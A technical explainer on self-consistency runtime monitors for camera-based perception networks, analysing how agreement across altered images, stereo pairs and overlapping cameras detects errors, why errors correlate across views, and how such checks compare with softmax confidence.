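# Checking a perception network against itself: agreement across altered images, stereo pairs and overlapping cameras

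## What a self-consistency check compares and what it can detect

A perception network is a neural network that turns sensor data, usually camera images, into a description of the surroundings, such as the class of an object, a box around each car and pedestrian, or the distance to the surface shown at each pixel. Driverless cars, drones and robots plan their movements from these outputs. A runtime monitor is software that runs alongside the network during use and raises an alarm when an output looks unreliable. A self-consistency check is a runtime monitor that runs one network on two or more views of the same scene and compares the outputs. A view can be the original image, an altered copy of it, or an image from another camera. Engineers also average a trained network's outputs across altered copies to get a better answer, and the term "test-time augmentation" covers both this averaging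 and the use of altered copies to check consistency.

If two outputs for one scene contradict each other, at least one of them is wrong, so a self-consistency check can detect an error without the right answer. It is much less clear how strongly agreement suggests that both outputs are right, because they come from the same trained weights. A network that has learned to overlook people in dark clothing may miss them in every view, and its outputs would then agree despite being wrong.

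### Why there is nothing to check against

Developers measure a network's accuracy on hand-labelled images. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023), in *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)*, list four ways in which an object detector can be wrong: it misses an object, reports one that does not exist, gives it the wrong class, or gives it the wrong size. A monitor on board a moving car cannot observe any of these errors directly, because each is a mismatch between the detector's output and the actual scene, and the car has no labels for the road ahead.

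In 2018 an automated Uber vehicle failed to detect and track a pedestrian with a bicycle correctly, and the pedestrian died, as Yatbaz, Dianati and Woodman recall in *Introspection of DNN-based Perception Functions in Automated Driving Systems*. Depending on the level of automation, a timely alarm can trigger a manoeuvre that brings the car to a low-risk state or a handover to a human.

Software testers face the same difficulty, which they call the oracle problem, because for many programs no one can say what the correct output is. Metamorphic testing works around this by checking whether the outputs of several runs relate to each other as expected. *Metamorphic Testing of Vision-Language Action-Enabled Robots* (2026) gives the example of an object recogniser that should find the same objects in a video whether it plays forwards or backwards. A self-consistency check applies this idea to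 each image as it arrives, instead of to a test set before release.

A self-consistency check needs no second model, no new training and no labels to compute its score. By contrast, a monitor that learns to predict failures from a detector's internal signals needs labelled training data. Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026), in *TRIM*, trained one on 22,507 frames, each of which needed human annotation to establish whether the detector had missed something. A self-consistency check also leaves the network unchanged, which helps in regulated industries because it preserves any certification the network already has, as Schotschneider, Pavlitska and Zöllner (2025) note in *Runtime Safety Monitoring of Deep Neural Networks for Perception*. Designers still need some labelled data to know how many errors a given alarm threshold will catch.

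### The procedure

Whatever the network's task, the check has four steps.

1. Make a second view of the scene, for instance by mirroring the image, brightening it, or taking the frame that another camera recorded at the same moment.
2. Run the same network on that view.
3. Apply the output mapping, which brings the output for the second view into the coordinates of the first.
4. Measure the disagreement between the two outputs, and raise an alarm if it exceeds a threshold.

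The third step depends on how the correct output should change when the image is altered. *Test-Time Canonicalization by Foundation Models for Robust Perception* (Singhal, Feng and colleagues, 2025) describes two possibilities. Let *x* be the image, *t* the alteration and *f* the network. An output is invariant if *f*(*t*(*x*)) = *f*(*x*). For example, a picture of a dog should keep the same class label after a small rotation, so the output needs no mapping. An output is equivariant if *f*(*t*(*x*)) = *t′*(*f*(*x*)), where *t′* is the matching change to the output. A box around a pedestrian should be equivariant. If the image is 1,000 pixels wide and the box runs from pixel 200 to pixel 260, it should run from 740 to 800 in the mirrored image.

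Suppose the network puts it at 745 to 805. The output mapping undoes the mirroring, which gives 195 to 255. Boxes are usually compared by intersection over union (IoU), the area that two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. If the heights match, these two share 55 pixels of width out of 65, an IoU of about 0.85, which most designers would count as agreement.

For class labels, the simplest measure is label stability, the fraction of altered copies that keep the original predicted class. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (Kalita and Singh, 2026) uses six mild alterations: a two-degree rotation, slightly more brightness, slightly more contrast, weak noise, a light blur and JPEG compression. If one of the six changes the label, stability is 0.83.

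Six copies plus the original make seven runs per image, and the measured slowdown on a laptop graphics card was between 8 and 15 times. The delay matters more in a car than in a laboratory, because a perception module that handles ten frames a second has a tenth of a second for each, and the car keeps moving while the check runs.

### Four cases, one of them invisible

For example, the network processes both a camera image of a pedestrian on the road ahead and a mirrored copy of that image. The car acts on the output for the original.

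| Original image | Mirrored copy | Alarm | The output the car uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian detected | Pedestrian detected | No | Right |
| Pedestrian detected | Pedestrian missed | Yes | Right, so the alarm is false |
| Pedestrian missed | Pedestrian detected | Yes | Wrong, and the check catches it |
| Pedestrian missed | Pedestrian missed | No | Wrong, and nothing happens |

The two middle rows contain a view-dependent error, one that appears in some views of the scene and not in others. The last row is a shared error. The network makes it in every view, the outputs match, and from the monitor's side the row is indistinguishable from an empty road on which everything is working. (Where more than two answers are possible, two wrong outputs can still differ, say "cyclist" in one view and "signpost" in the other, and then the alarm does go off.)

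A disagreement also does not reveal which view is right. If no pedestrian is present but the network falsely detects one in one of the two views, the monitor receives the same input as in the middle rows, a box in one view and none in the other. An alarm is therefore a reason to slow down or hand over control, but it cannot by itself correct the output. Adding a third view and taking a majority vote would identify the right answer only if most views are usually right.

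Whether a check can detect a shared error depends on the alteration. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Consistency Has a Computable Blind Spot*, treat a systematic error as a fixed rule that distorts the right answer. They prove that a comparison misses the error exactly when the error and the output mapping commute, meaning that the result is the same whichever is applied first. When the output should stay unchanged, as with class labels, the mapping does nothing and therefore commutes with every such error. A check on class labels therefore cannot detect any error of this kind, however many altered copies it uses.

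Comparing a detector's boxes in an image and its mirrored copy can reveal some errors but not others. If the detector places every box 10 pixels too far to the right in both images, the error points left once the mirrored boxes are mapped back, so the two boxes for each object sit 20 pixels apart. The comparison can't reveal that a detector draws every box a tenth too tall, because mirroring doesn't change heights. It also can't reveal a pedestrian missed in both images, because there are no boxes to compare.

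Khanbayov and Kurban tested their theory on models that read charts, where a researcher can edit the underlying data and so knows how the answer must change. Among 97 wrong answers that had stayed mostly stable when only the chart's style changed, these edits exposed 54%, but they also flagged 14% of correct answers. Nobody can edit a street this way, so these rates do not apply to driving, though the logic does. Their companion paper, *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* (2026), makes the general point that agreement establishes a property of a model's answers but not their correctness.

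Stable errors are also common in practice, at least on some data. One of Kalita and Singh's retinal-scan classifiers labeled only 63% of test images correctly, yet on average it gave 91% of the altered copies the same label as the original. Even if every changed label had belonged to a wrong prediction, the wrong predictions would have stayed the same under more than three quarters of the alterations.

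### The cheap rival, and how to keep score

A check that costs several runs has to beat what a single run already provides. For a classifier, that is softmax confidence. The last layer of the network produces a raw score *z* for each class, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Raw scores of 4 for "pedestrian", 2 for "cyclist" and 1 for "signpost" give probabilities of 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, and the confidence is 0.84.

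A network's confidence scores look more trustworthy than they are. Cheng and colleagues trained a network on handwritten digits and then showed it 10,000 pictures of clothing; for about 4,000 of them, it named a digit with a probability above 0.95. Still, confidence is hard to beat at telling right predictions from wrong ones on ordinary images. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (2026) still treats it as the standard baseline for this task, and finds that scores designed to recognise unfamiliar inputs from a network's internal features do consistently worse than confidence when applied to it.

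A monitor can raise a false alarm by rejecting a correct output, or miss an error by accepting a wrong one. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of failure but increases the other. To compare scores without fixing a threshold, researchers use the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a score ranks a random correct output above a random wrong one, with ties counting half. Random ranking gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Suppose three correct outputs have label stabilities of 1, 1 and 0.83, and two wrong ones have 1 and 0.5. Of the six pairs, the correct output wins three, ties two and loses one, so the AUROC is 4/6, or 0.67. It falls short of 1 only because one wrong output, a shared error, has perfect stability.

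On this measure, the self-consistency check did worse than softmax confidence when Kalita and Singh evaluated convolutional classifiers on unaltered test images. Softmax confidence, which needs one run of the network, scored 0.876. The check, which combined label stability with how much the confidence changed over seven runs, scored 0.819.

An object detector's confidence scores may not reveal a missed pedestrian, because the miss may leave no box and so no score. In the TRIM experiments, Yatbaz and colleagues tested whether a laser-scan detector's highest score in each frame could warn of missed road users. The AUROC was 0.436, worse than chance, probably because the frames with misses tended to be crowded and so also contained some easy, high-scoring object. Comparing outputs from two views can reveal a miss if the pedestrian appears in only one of them.

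An AUROC also doesn't show how many false alarms a monitor would raise in use. TRIM's best monitor had an AUROC of 0.704. When it was set to catch half of the frames with a missed object, it raised a false alarm on 24% of the frames without one, and this rose to 76% when it was set to catch 95%. Good frames outnumbered bad ones by more than five to one in that test, so even the lower setting means about 1,200 false alarms alongside about 460 correct ones. Where to put the threshold depends on how serious each kind of mistake is. For this reason, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), who work on runway detection for landing aircraft, measure three things separately in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*: the dangerous images that a monitor filters out, the dangerous images that remain, and the safe images that it wrongly rejects.

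### Where the check sits among other monitors

Many monitors check a network's inputs or operating conditions without using its outputs. One may test whether the aircraft is inside the approach path the system was designed for, another whether the image is darker than any in the training set. Dario and colleagues distinguish these from monitors that check the model's own signals and outputs for signs of failure. Self-consistency checks belong to the second group, as does softmax confidence. The distinction is useful because networks can fail on ordinary images and often succeed on unusual ones.

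Surveys classify the check differently. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) puts altered copies of an image under output monitoring, where researchers have mostly used them to catch deliberately manipulated images, and puts a second camera under external sensors. *Run-Time Monitoring of Machine Learning for Robotic Perception* (Rahman, Corke and Dayoub, 2021) groups monitors by what they look for, so it places an early monitor that transfers detections between the two cameras of a stereo pair with others that look for inconsistency over time or between sensors. The second grouping is more helpful here because it shows an assumption that all these methods share. As Yatbaz and colleagues note in their review of driving systems, looking for inconsistencies can reveal unreliable decisions only if enough other decisions are correct.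 When one network processes two views, that condition holds only to the extent that its errors on each view fall on different scenes, which depends on how likely it is to be wrong on both views together.

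## Why two views of one network tend to fail together

Suppose a network errs on 5% of images. If its errors on different views of a scene were independent, it would err on both of two views in 0.25% of scenes, and on all three of three views in about 0.01%. Bai, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *Can One-Shot Test-Time Data Augmentation Help with Generalization?*, offer this kind of calculation only as an idealized thought experiment. Real errors are not independent, because some scenes are harder than others. A pedestrian in a bright coat on an empty road is easy to detect in nearly every view, while one in dark clothing, half hidden by a van, is hard in nearly every view, so errors on different views tend to occur in the same scenes.

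### Scene difficulty

Scene difficulty, written *t*(*x*), is the probability that the network errs on a randomly chosen view of scene *x*. The views come from a fixed recipe, such as a small random rotation and a random change in brightness. The average of *t*(*x*) over all scenes is the network's ordinary error rate, *p*.

For any one scene, the probability that two independently drawn views both produce an error is *t* × *t*. Averaging over scenes gives

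$$P(\text{both err}) = E[t^2] = p^2 + \mathrm{Var}(t)$$

where the last step is just the definition of variance. The independence calculation leaves out the variance. Because variance is never negative, two views fail together at least as often as independence predicts, and they match the prediction only if every scene is equally hard. At the other extreme, the network is always right on some scenes and always wrong on the rest. Then E[*t*²] equals *p*, and comparing views never exposes an error. For a network with a 5% error rate, the rate of joint errors can therefore lie anywhere between 0.25% and 5%.

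Popov and Littlewood (2004), in *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, give the same result in a form that suits a monitor. If the network makes an error on the first view, the probability that it also makes one on the second is *p* + Var(*t*)/*p*. An error on one view is evidence that the scene is hard, so an error on the other is more likely.

The argument comes from software engineering. Engineers hoped to make critical programs such as flight-control software more reliable by having several teams write them separately and letting the programs vote, an arrangement called an N-version system. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that even programs written in isolation will not fail independently if programmers are more likely to make mistakes on some inputs than on others. They compare this to tossing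 two similar coins. Each coin lands tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another. If someone picks the condition at random, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails with probability 0.26 instead of the 0.25 expected if they were independent.

That gap grows quickly when failures are rare. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's illustrations, the average program fails on 2 inputs in 10,000, and no input causes more than a tenth of all programs to fail. If the programs failed independently, five of them voting would bring the system's failure rate below one in a billion, but because some inputs are harder than others, it takes seventeen.

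Experiments with real programs support the argument. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, had AI coding agents write 48 versions of a missile-launch program and ran them all on a million random inputs. Two or more versions failed together on 429 inputs, whereas about 115 would be expected if they failed independently. Many of these joint failures came from hard or ambiguous passages in the specification. Voting still reduced the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three.

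Those programs contained different code, whereas two runs of one network share every weight and differ only in their input pixels. If the alteration is mild, even the pixels barely differ, and most scenes will have a difficulty close to 0 or 1.

### Two networks with the same accuracy

Suppose two networks both err on 5% of images. The first network's errors are spread evenly, so every scene has a difficulty of 0.05. The second network is wrong in every view of 4% of scenes, perhaps because those scenes show something rare in its training data. Its remaining errors are spread evenly over the other 96%, so each of those scenes has a difficulty of about 0.01.

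With evenly spread errors, both views err in 0.25% of scenes, and the check exposes 95% of the errors in the output the car uses. With concentrated errors, both views err in about 4.0% of scenes, and the check exposes only about 20%.

An alarm goes off when exactly one view is wrong, which happens in a share 2(*p* − E[*t*²]) of scenes. That is 9.5% of scenes when errors are evenly spread and about 2.0% when they are concentrated. Since both views are equally error-prone, the output the car uses is correct in half of these alarms.

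Adding views helps little when errors are concentrated in certain scenes. The probability that the network is wrong on all *K* views is E[*t*^*K*], which cannot fall below the share of scenes on which the network is always wrong. The table gives the expected counts for 10,000 scenes if an alarm goes off whenever any view differs from the others.

| Network and check | Wrong outputs caught | Wrong outputs missed | False alarms |
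|---|---|---|---|
| Errors spread evenly, 2 views | 475 | 25 | 475 |
| Errors spread evenly, 7 views | 500 | 0 | 2,517 |
| Errors concentrated, 2 views | 99 | 401 | 99 |
| Errors concentrated, 7 views | 100 | 400 | 579 |

For the network with concentrated errors, five more runs per image catch one more error in 10,000 scenes and add 480 false alarms. Requiring several views to disagree before the alarm goes off would cut the false alarms, but no voting rule can detect the errors in the 400 scenes where every view gives the same wrong answer.

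The two networks have the same accuracy on a labelled test set but different alarm rates. Dividing the two-view alarm rate by 2*p* gives the share of errors that the check catches, which is 95% for the network with evenly spread errors and 20% for the one with concentrated errors. So if a network is known to err on 5% of images and its monitor hardly ever goes off, the monitor is missing most of the errors.

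### When outputs are not simply right or wrong, and views are not alike

The formula assumes that an output is either right or wrong and that any two wrong outputs match. But with many classes, two wrong labels can differ. *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sorts each pair of original and altered images into five states that cover this possibility. For a monitor, these states amount to the following:

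| Original image | Altered copy | Wei and colleagues' term | Result for a monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Retained correctness | No alarm needed |
| Right | Wrong | Harmful flip | False alarm |
| Wrong | Right | Correction | Error caught |
| Wrong | Wrong, with a different label | Changed error | Error caught |
| Wrong | Wrong, with the same label | Persistent error | Error missed |

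Changed errors, where the network gives a different wrong label to each image, make the check somewhat better than the simple formula suggests. Assuming Kalita and Singh's retinal-scan classifier was as accurate on altered copies as on the originals, comparing each original with one copy would catch about 12% of the classifier's errors if there were no changed errors, and about 24% if every label change were a changed error.

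The other assumption is that both views come from the same recipe. In practice, a check often compares an original image with an altered one, or the images from two differently placed cameras, and a scene may be hard in one and easy in the other. Popov and Littlewood describe a version of the model for programs written by two different methods, and it carries over directly. If *t*₁ and *t*₂ are the difficulties of a scene for two kinds of view, with averages *p*₁ and *p*₂, then

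$$P(\text{both err}) = p_1 p_2 + \mathrm{Cov}(t_1, t_2)$$

A covariance, unlike a variance, can be negative. If the scenes that are hard for one kind of view tended to be easy for the other, the two views would fail together less often than if their failures were independent. A low sun that dazzles only one of two cameras lowers the covariance.

The covariance is probably positive for altered copies of a single image. Wei and colleagues gave 44 classifiers 18 digitally corrupted copies of each image and averaged the probability that each classifier gave to the true class, as an estimate of how easy the scene is. They then tested the classifiers on photographs of the same images shown on a screen or printed. Among images that a classifier had originally labelled correctly, the average predicted which ones it would get wrong in the new photographs, with an AUROC of 0.85 for screens and 0.80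 for prints under mild conditions. When they gave each image the score of another image from the same class, the AUROC dropped to 0.55 and 0.58. Difficulty therefore depends largely on the individual image rather than its class, and it carries over from one kind of alteration to a very different one.

### Averaging depends on the same disagreement

Engineers used test-time augmentation to improve accuracy before many of them used it to raise alarms, and the theory of when averaging helps turns out to be about the same quantity. For a task with two classes, Bai and colleagues split the effect of averaging an original image with one altered copy into an accuracy term and a diversity term. Let *e*₀ be the error rate on originals, *e*₁ the error rate on altered copies, and *d* the share of scenes on which the two outputs disagree. Their result then becomes

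$$\text{change in risk} = \frac{e_1 - e_0}{2} - \frac{d}{4}$$

Here a wrong answer has a risk of 1, a right answer 0, and a disagreement, which leaves the average undecided, 0.25. The first term is the added risk from using a less accurate view, and the second is the benefit of diversity. The alarm rate of a self-consistency check is *d*. With equally accurate views, averaging lowers the risk by about 2.4 percentage points for the network with evenly spread errors and by about 0.5 for the one with concentrated errors.

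Even this gain depends on giving undecided results partial credit. If a coin toss settled every disagreement, the combined error rate would be the average of *e*₀ and *e*₁, and two equally accurate views would be no better than one.

Kimura (2024), in *Understanding Test-Time Augmentation*, derives a similar split for numerical outputs such as distances. The squared error of the average equals the average squared error of the views minus their "ambiguity", which is the average squared distance of the views from their own mean. Suppose a car is 20 metres away and two views give 19 and 23 metres. The squared errors are 1 and 9, with a mean of 5. The estimates average 21 metres and each lies 2 metres from that, so the ambiguity is 4 and the squared error of the average is 5 − 4 = 1. If the views give 22 and 24 metres instead, the mean squared error is 10 and the ambiguity is only 1, so the average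 has a squared error of 9. Both views put the car too far away, and they differ by only 2 metres although their average is off by 3.

Kimura shows that averaging over *m* views would divide the squared error by *m* if the views' errors averaged zero and were uncorrelated. He does not expect this reduction in practice, because the same model processes every view and the correlations "will be very high".

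### The price of more different views

A stronger alteration makes the two views less alike, so whatever misled the network in the original image is less likely to mislead it again. This lowers the covariance, but the altered image is also less like the training data, which raises *e*₁.

Suppose the network errs on 5% of originals and 15% of heavily altered copies, and that these errors are completely independent, an assumption that favors the check. The check then catches 85% of the errors on originals, or 4.25% of all scenes, but raises false alarms on 14.25%. The difference is 10 points, the same as the drop in accuracy caused by the alteration. In the terms of Wei and colleagues, harmful flips minus corrections always equals the drop in accuracy, whatever the covariance between the errors.

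In *I Can't Believe TTA Is Not Better* (Medeiros, 2026), averaging predictions over 50 altered copies of each image lowered accuracy in 11 of 12 combinations of network and medical dataset. A ResNet-18, a common convolutional network, fell from 87.0% to 55.4% on tissue images. Replacing the original with a single altered copy lowered its accuracy by as much as 43 points, and averaging up to 100 copies recovered only part of the loss. Random errors would have cancelled out over that many copies, so the network must have made much the same mistakes on most of them. A check that compared the original with the copy that caused the 43-point drop would have raised false alarms on at least 43% of images.

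Medeiros mainly blames batch normalization, which rescales a network's internal signals using averages recorded during training, here on unaltered images. The images were only 28 pixels wide, so even a modest rotation changed a large share of the pixels. Both factors make the result a poor guide to a road camera, where the same rotation would do less damage.

*iStructTab* (2026) has a similar result for a network that classifies skin lesions. The test used five copies of each image, altered by flips, rotations of up to 15 degrees, mild brightness and contrast changes, and weak noise. For 42% of images, the network gave at least one copy a different label from the original. Since the network was wrong on 15% of the originals, at least 27% of all images would have produced a false alarm. A majority vote over the copies lowered accuracy from 85% to 69%.

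A good second view has to be both different and faithful, and Bai and colleagues tested several ways of producing one. Their classifier had to distinguish five kinds of object after seeing one labelled example of each, and its accuracy was 63.3% without extra views. Adding one view made by standard edits, such as rotation and colour changes, lowered this to 57.9%. A view that an image generator redrew from the original raised it to 67.1%, but a view generated without the original lowered it to 53.9%. Real photographs of other objects of the same kind raised it to 78.0%, though part of that gain came from having a second real example of each kind rather than from diversity. Still, the gap between 57.9% and 67.1% suggests that simple edits, which most self-consistency checks use, add little new information.

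### Training a network to agree with itself

Developers can keep a network accurate on altered images by training it on the same alterations. Most do, since this usually improves accuracy in general, but it also undermines the check.

Training adjusts the network's weights until an image and a shifted copy of it both produce the same correct label. The network learns to give the same output despite the shift, and it does so on new images whether or not it identifies the object correctly. If each scene in a group had a difficulty of 0.3 before this training, the network might afterwards be right in every view of 70% of the scenes and wrong in every view of the other 30%. Its error rate would be unchanged, but comparing views would catch none of the errors.

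In *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again* (2019), a network trained without shifted images gave two randomly shifted copies of an image the same label 88.1% of the time. *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks* (2020) reports that training on shifted images raises this agreement, and that a redesigned network reaches 100%. The ordinary and redesigned networks had about the same accuracy when both were trained on shifted images.

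*Alias-Free ViT* (2025) shows how much a monitor can lose this way, although it changed the network's design rather than its training. The standard network labelled 70.4% of test images correctly and kept the same label for 83.7% of all test images after a random shift. The redesigned network had almost the same accuracy, 70.5%, but kept the same label for 99.2%. Comparing an image with one shifted copy can catch an error only if the label changes, so this check could catch at most 55% of the standard network's errors (16.3 points out of 29.6) and at most 3% of the redesigned network's (0.8 out of 29.5).

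A network that is exactly invariant to an alteration gives the same output for the original and altered images, so comparing the two outputs can't expose an error. *On Uncertainty Calibration for Equivariant Functions* (Berman, Ginesin and colleagues, 2025) studies invariant classifiers, whose confidence also stays the same, and restates an earlier proof that such a network must make errors wherever the alteration changes the right answer. For example, a digit classifier that ignores rotation gives a 6 and an upside-down 6 the same label, although the second is a 9. It must be wrong about at least one of them, and rotating the image can't show which.

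This creates a conflict between the two uses of test-time augmentation. Kimura concludes that developers should train on the same alterations that they later average over. That is sensible advice for accuracy, but in a monitor it removes much of the disagreement that the alarm depends on. Popov and Littlewood describe a similar trade-off in back-to-back software testing, which runs several programs on the same inputs and looks for differences. Programmers fix the faults that the differences reveal, so each program improves, but the remaining faults are increasingly ones the programs share. Anyone choosing alterations for a self-consistency check therefore needs to know which ones the network was trained on, and most published descriptions of a network's training list them.

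## Comparing class labels under small image changes

Class labels are the simplest output to check because they need no output mapping. Running the network again on altered images is worthwhile only if it adds information about whether a prediction is correct. Kalita and Singh examined this with a short proof and 201 evaluations of trained classifiers, and found that the extra runs added almost no such information on ordinary images.

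### The six changes and the scores

The check makes six altered copies of each image. The table gives the strength of each change and the percentage of labels it flipped, averaged over four convolutional networks. CIFAR-10 and STL-10 contain small photographs of animals and vehicles, Intel-Scene contains outdoor scenes, and OCTMNIST contains retinal scans.

| Change | Strength | CIFAR-10 | STL-10 | Intel-Scene | OCTMNIST |
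|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 2 degrees | 9.8 | 3.6 | 5.2 | 0.0 |
| Brightness | × 1.1 | 2.8 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 3.7 |
| Contrast | × 1.1 | 2.5 | 0.7 | 1.1 | 3.6 |
| Random noise | 1% of the pixel range | 6.1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 21.9 |
| Blur | 3 × 3 pixels | 9.1 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 14.9 |
| JPEG compression | quality 75 | 21.7 | 5.1 | 3.2 | 2.3 |

The amount a change alters the pixels poorly predicts how many labels it flips. On CIFAR-10, compression alters the pixels about half as much as brightening does but flips nearly eight times as many labels. The two-degree rotation leaves the retinal scans unchanged. They are only 28 pixels wide, so the rotation moves each pixel less than half a pixel horizontally or vertically, and rounding returns it to its original position. A designer who did not look at the rotated copies would count each one as another view that agrees, even though it is identical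 to the original.

All six changes are mild enough to leave the content recognisable. Kalita and Singh showed a vision-language model 360 altered and 60 unaltered photographs without their labels, and it assigned all 420 to their original classes. Nobody ran the same check on the retinal scans.

From the *K* = 6 copies, the check computes label stability, *S*, and the confidence deviation, *D*, which is the average change in softmax confidence. If *c* is the confidence on the original and *c*ₖ the confidence on copy *k*, then

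$$D = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} |c - c_k|$$

The consistency score combines them, usually with equal weight (α = 0.5):

$$C = \alpha S + (1-\alpha)(1-D)$$

For example, a classifier labels an image "pedestrian" with a confidence of 0.81. It gives five altered copies the same label, each with a confidence of 0.70, and labels the sixth "cyclist" with a confidence of 0.51. Stability is 5/6, or 0.83. The deviation is (5 × 0.11 + 0.30)/6, or 0.14, and the consistency score is 0.85.

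The deviation compares the highest probability in each view, whichever class it belongs to. If a network switches from "pedestrian" at 0.8 to "cyclist" at 0.8, the deviation is therefore zero, and only the stability term records the switch.

A poorly trained model can also score well. Kalita and Singh trained the last layer of one network for only 50 steps, which left it 79% accurate with an average confidence of 0.26. Its confidence was so low everywhere that it barely changed between copies, and its average consistency score was 0.945. The fully trained version was 92% accurate and scored 0.955.

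### What it takes to flip a label

Logits are a classifier's raw class scores, and the logit margin is the gap between the highest and the second highest. Whatever the network or the alteration, a label can flip only if the alteration changes the difference between the top class's logit and another class's logit by at least this margin.

Let *z* be the logits for the original image, *z′* the logits for the altered copy, and Δ = *z′* − *z* the change. Class *a* is the original label, class *b* is the one that overtakes it, and γ is the logit margin.

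1. On the original image, *a* leads every other class by at least the margin, so *z*ₐ − *z*ᵦ ≥ γ.
2. On the copy, *b* has drawn level or gone ahead, so *z′*ᵦ ≥ *z′*ₐ.
3. Between the two images, *b* must therefore have gained at least γ on *a*, which means Δᵦ − Δₐ ≥ γ.
4. The square of Δᵦ − Δₐ is at most 2(Δₐ² + Δᵦ²), because the difference between the two is (Δₐ + Δᵦ)², which cannot be negative. So Δᵦ − Δₐ is at most √2 times the square root of Δₐ² + Δᵦ².
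5. That square root is at most the length of the whole change, ‖Δ‖, since the other classes can only add to it.

Together these give

$$\gamma \le \sqrt{2}\,\lVert \Delta \rVert$$

for every label that flips. If the margin is larger than √2 times the length of the change, the label stays the same.

Suppose the logits are 4.0 for "pedestrian", 2.5 for "cyclist" and 0 for "signpost", which gives a margin of 1.5.

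| Change in the logits | New logits | √2 × length of the change | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−0.8, +0.8, 0) | (3.2, 3.3, 0) | 1.6 | Flips to "cyclist" |
| (−0.3, +0.3, 0) | (3.7, 2.8, 0) | 0.6 | Stays "pedestrian" |
| (+0.8, +0.8, 0) | (4.8, 3.3, 0) | 1.6 | Stays "pedestrian" |

The last row shows that the inequality works in one direction only. A long change makes a flip possible but does not guarantee it. The change in this row is as long as the one in the top row, but it raises the scores of both leading classes equally, so the margin is still 1.5.

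### When agreement adds information

The inequality relates a label flip to the margin and the change in the logits. A single run already gives the margin, so any new information has to come from the change. According to Kalita and Singh, if the logits of right and wrong predictions with the same original logits tend to change in the same way when the image is altered, then label stability and confidence deviation add no information about correctness beyond the original logits. No score built from all three could then achieve a higher AUROC than the best score built from the original logits alone.

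For instance, suppose a network produces identical logits for 100 images and labels 80 correctly and 20 wrongly. If an alteration flips 10% of each group, 8 right labels and 2 wrong ones flip. Of the labels that flipped, 80% were right, the same share as in the whole set, so a flip doesn't help the monitor detect errors. But if the alteration flips 5% of the right labels and 50% of the wrong ones, 4 right labels and 10 wrong ones flip, and a flip is strong evidence of an error.

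In early work on these checks, researchers expected a classifier's outputs to vary more across altered copies of an image when it had mislabelled the original. *Confidence from Invariance to Image Transformations* (Bahat and Shakhnarovich, 2018) illustrates this with two STL-10 photographs that a classifier labelled with equal confidence. Across altered copies, the softmax values fluctuated for the mislabelled photograph and stayed fairly steady for the correctly labelled one. Bahat and Shakhnarovich trained a second classifier to recognise errors from such responses.

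Kalita and Singh looked for the same pattern in 84 runs, covering 28 combinations of network and dataset with three random seeds each. They sorted the images in each run into ten groups with similar logit margins and checked whether, within these groups, the average length of the change in the logits was greater for wrong predictions than for right ones. The AUROC was 0.515, barely above chance, and exceeded 0.5 in only 37 of the 84 runs. Label stability had a slightly higher AUROC within the groups, at 0.535.

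So the contrast in Bahat and Shakhnarovich's pair of photographs is not typical, at least for these mild image changes and when only the length of the change in the network's response is measured. The test does not show whether the direction of that change matters, and a second classifier trained on the full responses could learn to use it. The result also applies only to unaltered test images. The same study found that consistency can add information on noisy or deliberately manipulated images, where confidence is misleading.

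### Results on unaltered test images

The main comparison used four convolutional networks on the four datasets, again with three seeds each, for a total of 48 runs. The networks kept their weights from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and only a new last layer was trained on each dataset. Each run scored 1,000 images. The table gives the AUROC for telling right predictions from wrong ones.

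| Dataset | Softmax confidence | Consistency score | Label stability alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.883 | 0.802 | 0.737 |
| STL-10 | 0.950 | 0.918 | 0.766 |
| Intel-Scene | 0.892 | 0.861 | 0.683 |
| OCTMNIST | 0.778 | 0.693 | 0.616 |
| All | 0.876 | 0.819 | 0.700 |

The consistency score was lower than softmax confidence in all 16 combinations of network and dataset, despite taking 8 to 15 times as long to compute. The average gap was 0.057 (95% confidence interval 0.043 to 0.073).

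Label stability does badly partly because it gives most images the same score. On STL-10 the six flip rates add up to 14.3%, so at least 85% of images kept their label in every altered copy. These images all score 1, so the check cannot rank the wrong predictions among them below the right ones. Softmax confidence, by contrast, gives nearly every image a different value.

The gap also appeared in other networks, so the hastily trained last layer in the earlier ones may not explain it. For 14 networks trained fully on CIFAR-10, the consistency score reached 0.904 and softmax confidence 0.920. The consistency score outperformed confidence in 3 of those 42 runs. For vision transformers, networks that process an image as a set of patches, the figures were 0.855 and 0.891.

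The check was weakest on confident errors, where a monitor would be most useful. Among predictions with a confidence of at least 0.90, label stability had an AUROC of 0.508, which is close to chance. Each run had only about 15 such errors among roughly 600 images, too few for a reliable estimate, but this figure is an average over many runs. The network repeats these wrong labels in the altered copies about as reliably as it repeats correct ones, so most of them are shared errors.

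On the same confident predictions, the combined consistency score reached 0.692, while the logit margin from a single run reached 0.773. Much of what the deviation measures is probably just confidence. Softmax flattens out near 1, so the same change in logits produces a smaller deviation when the prediction is very confident. With two classes, reducing the margin by 0.5 lowers the confidence from 0.91 to 0.86 if the margin starts at 2.3, but only from 0.999 to 0.998 if it starts at 6.9.

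A check that predicts correctness less well than confidence could still improve predictions when combined with it. To test this, Kalita and Singh fitted a model that predicts correctness from confidence and margin, then added label stability, which raised the AUROC by 0.001. Adding the deviation as well lowered the AUROC to 0.001 below its original value.

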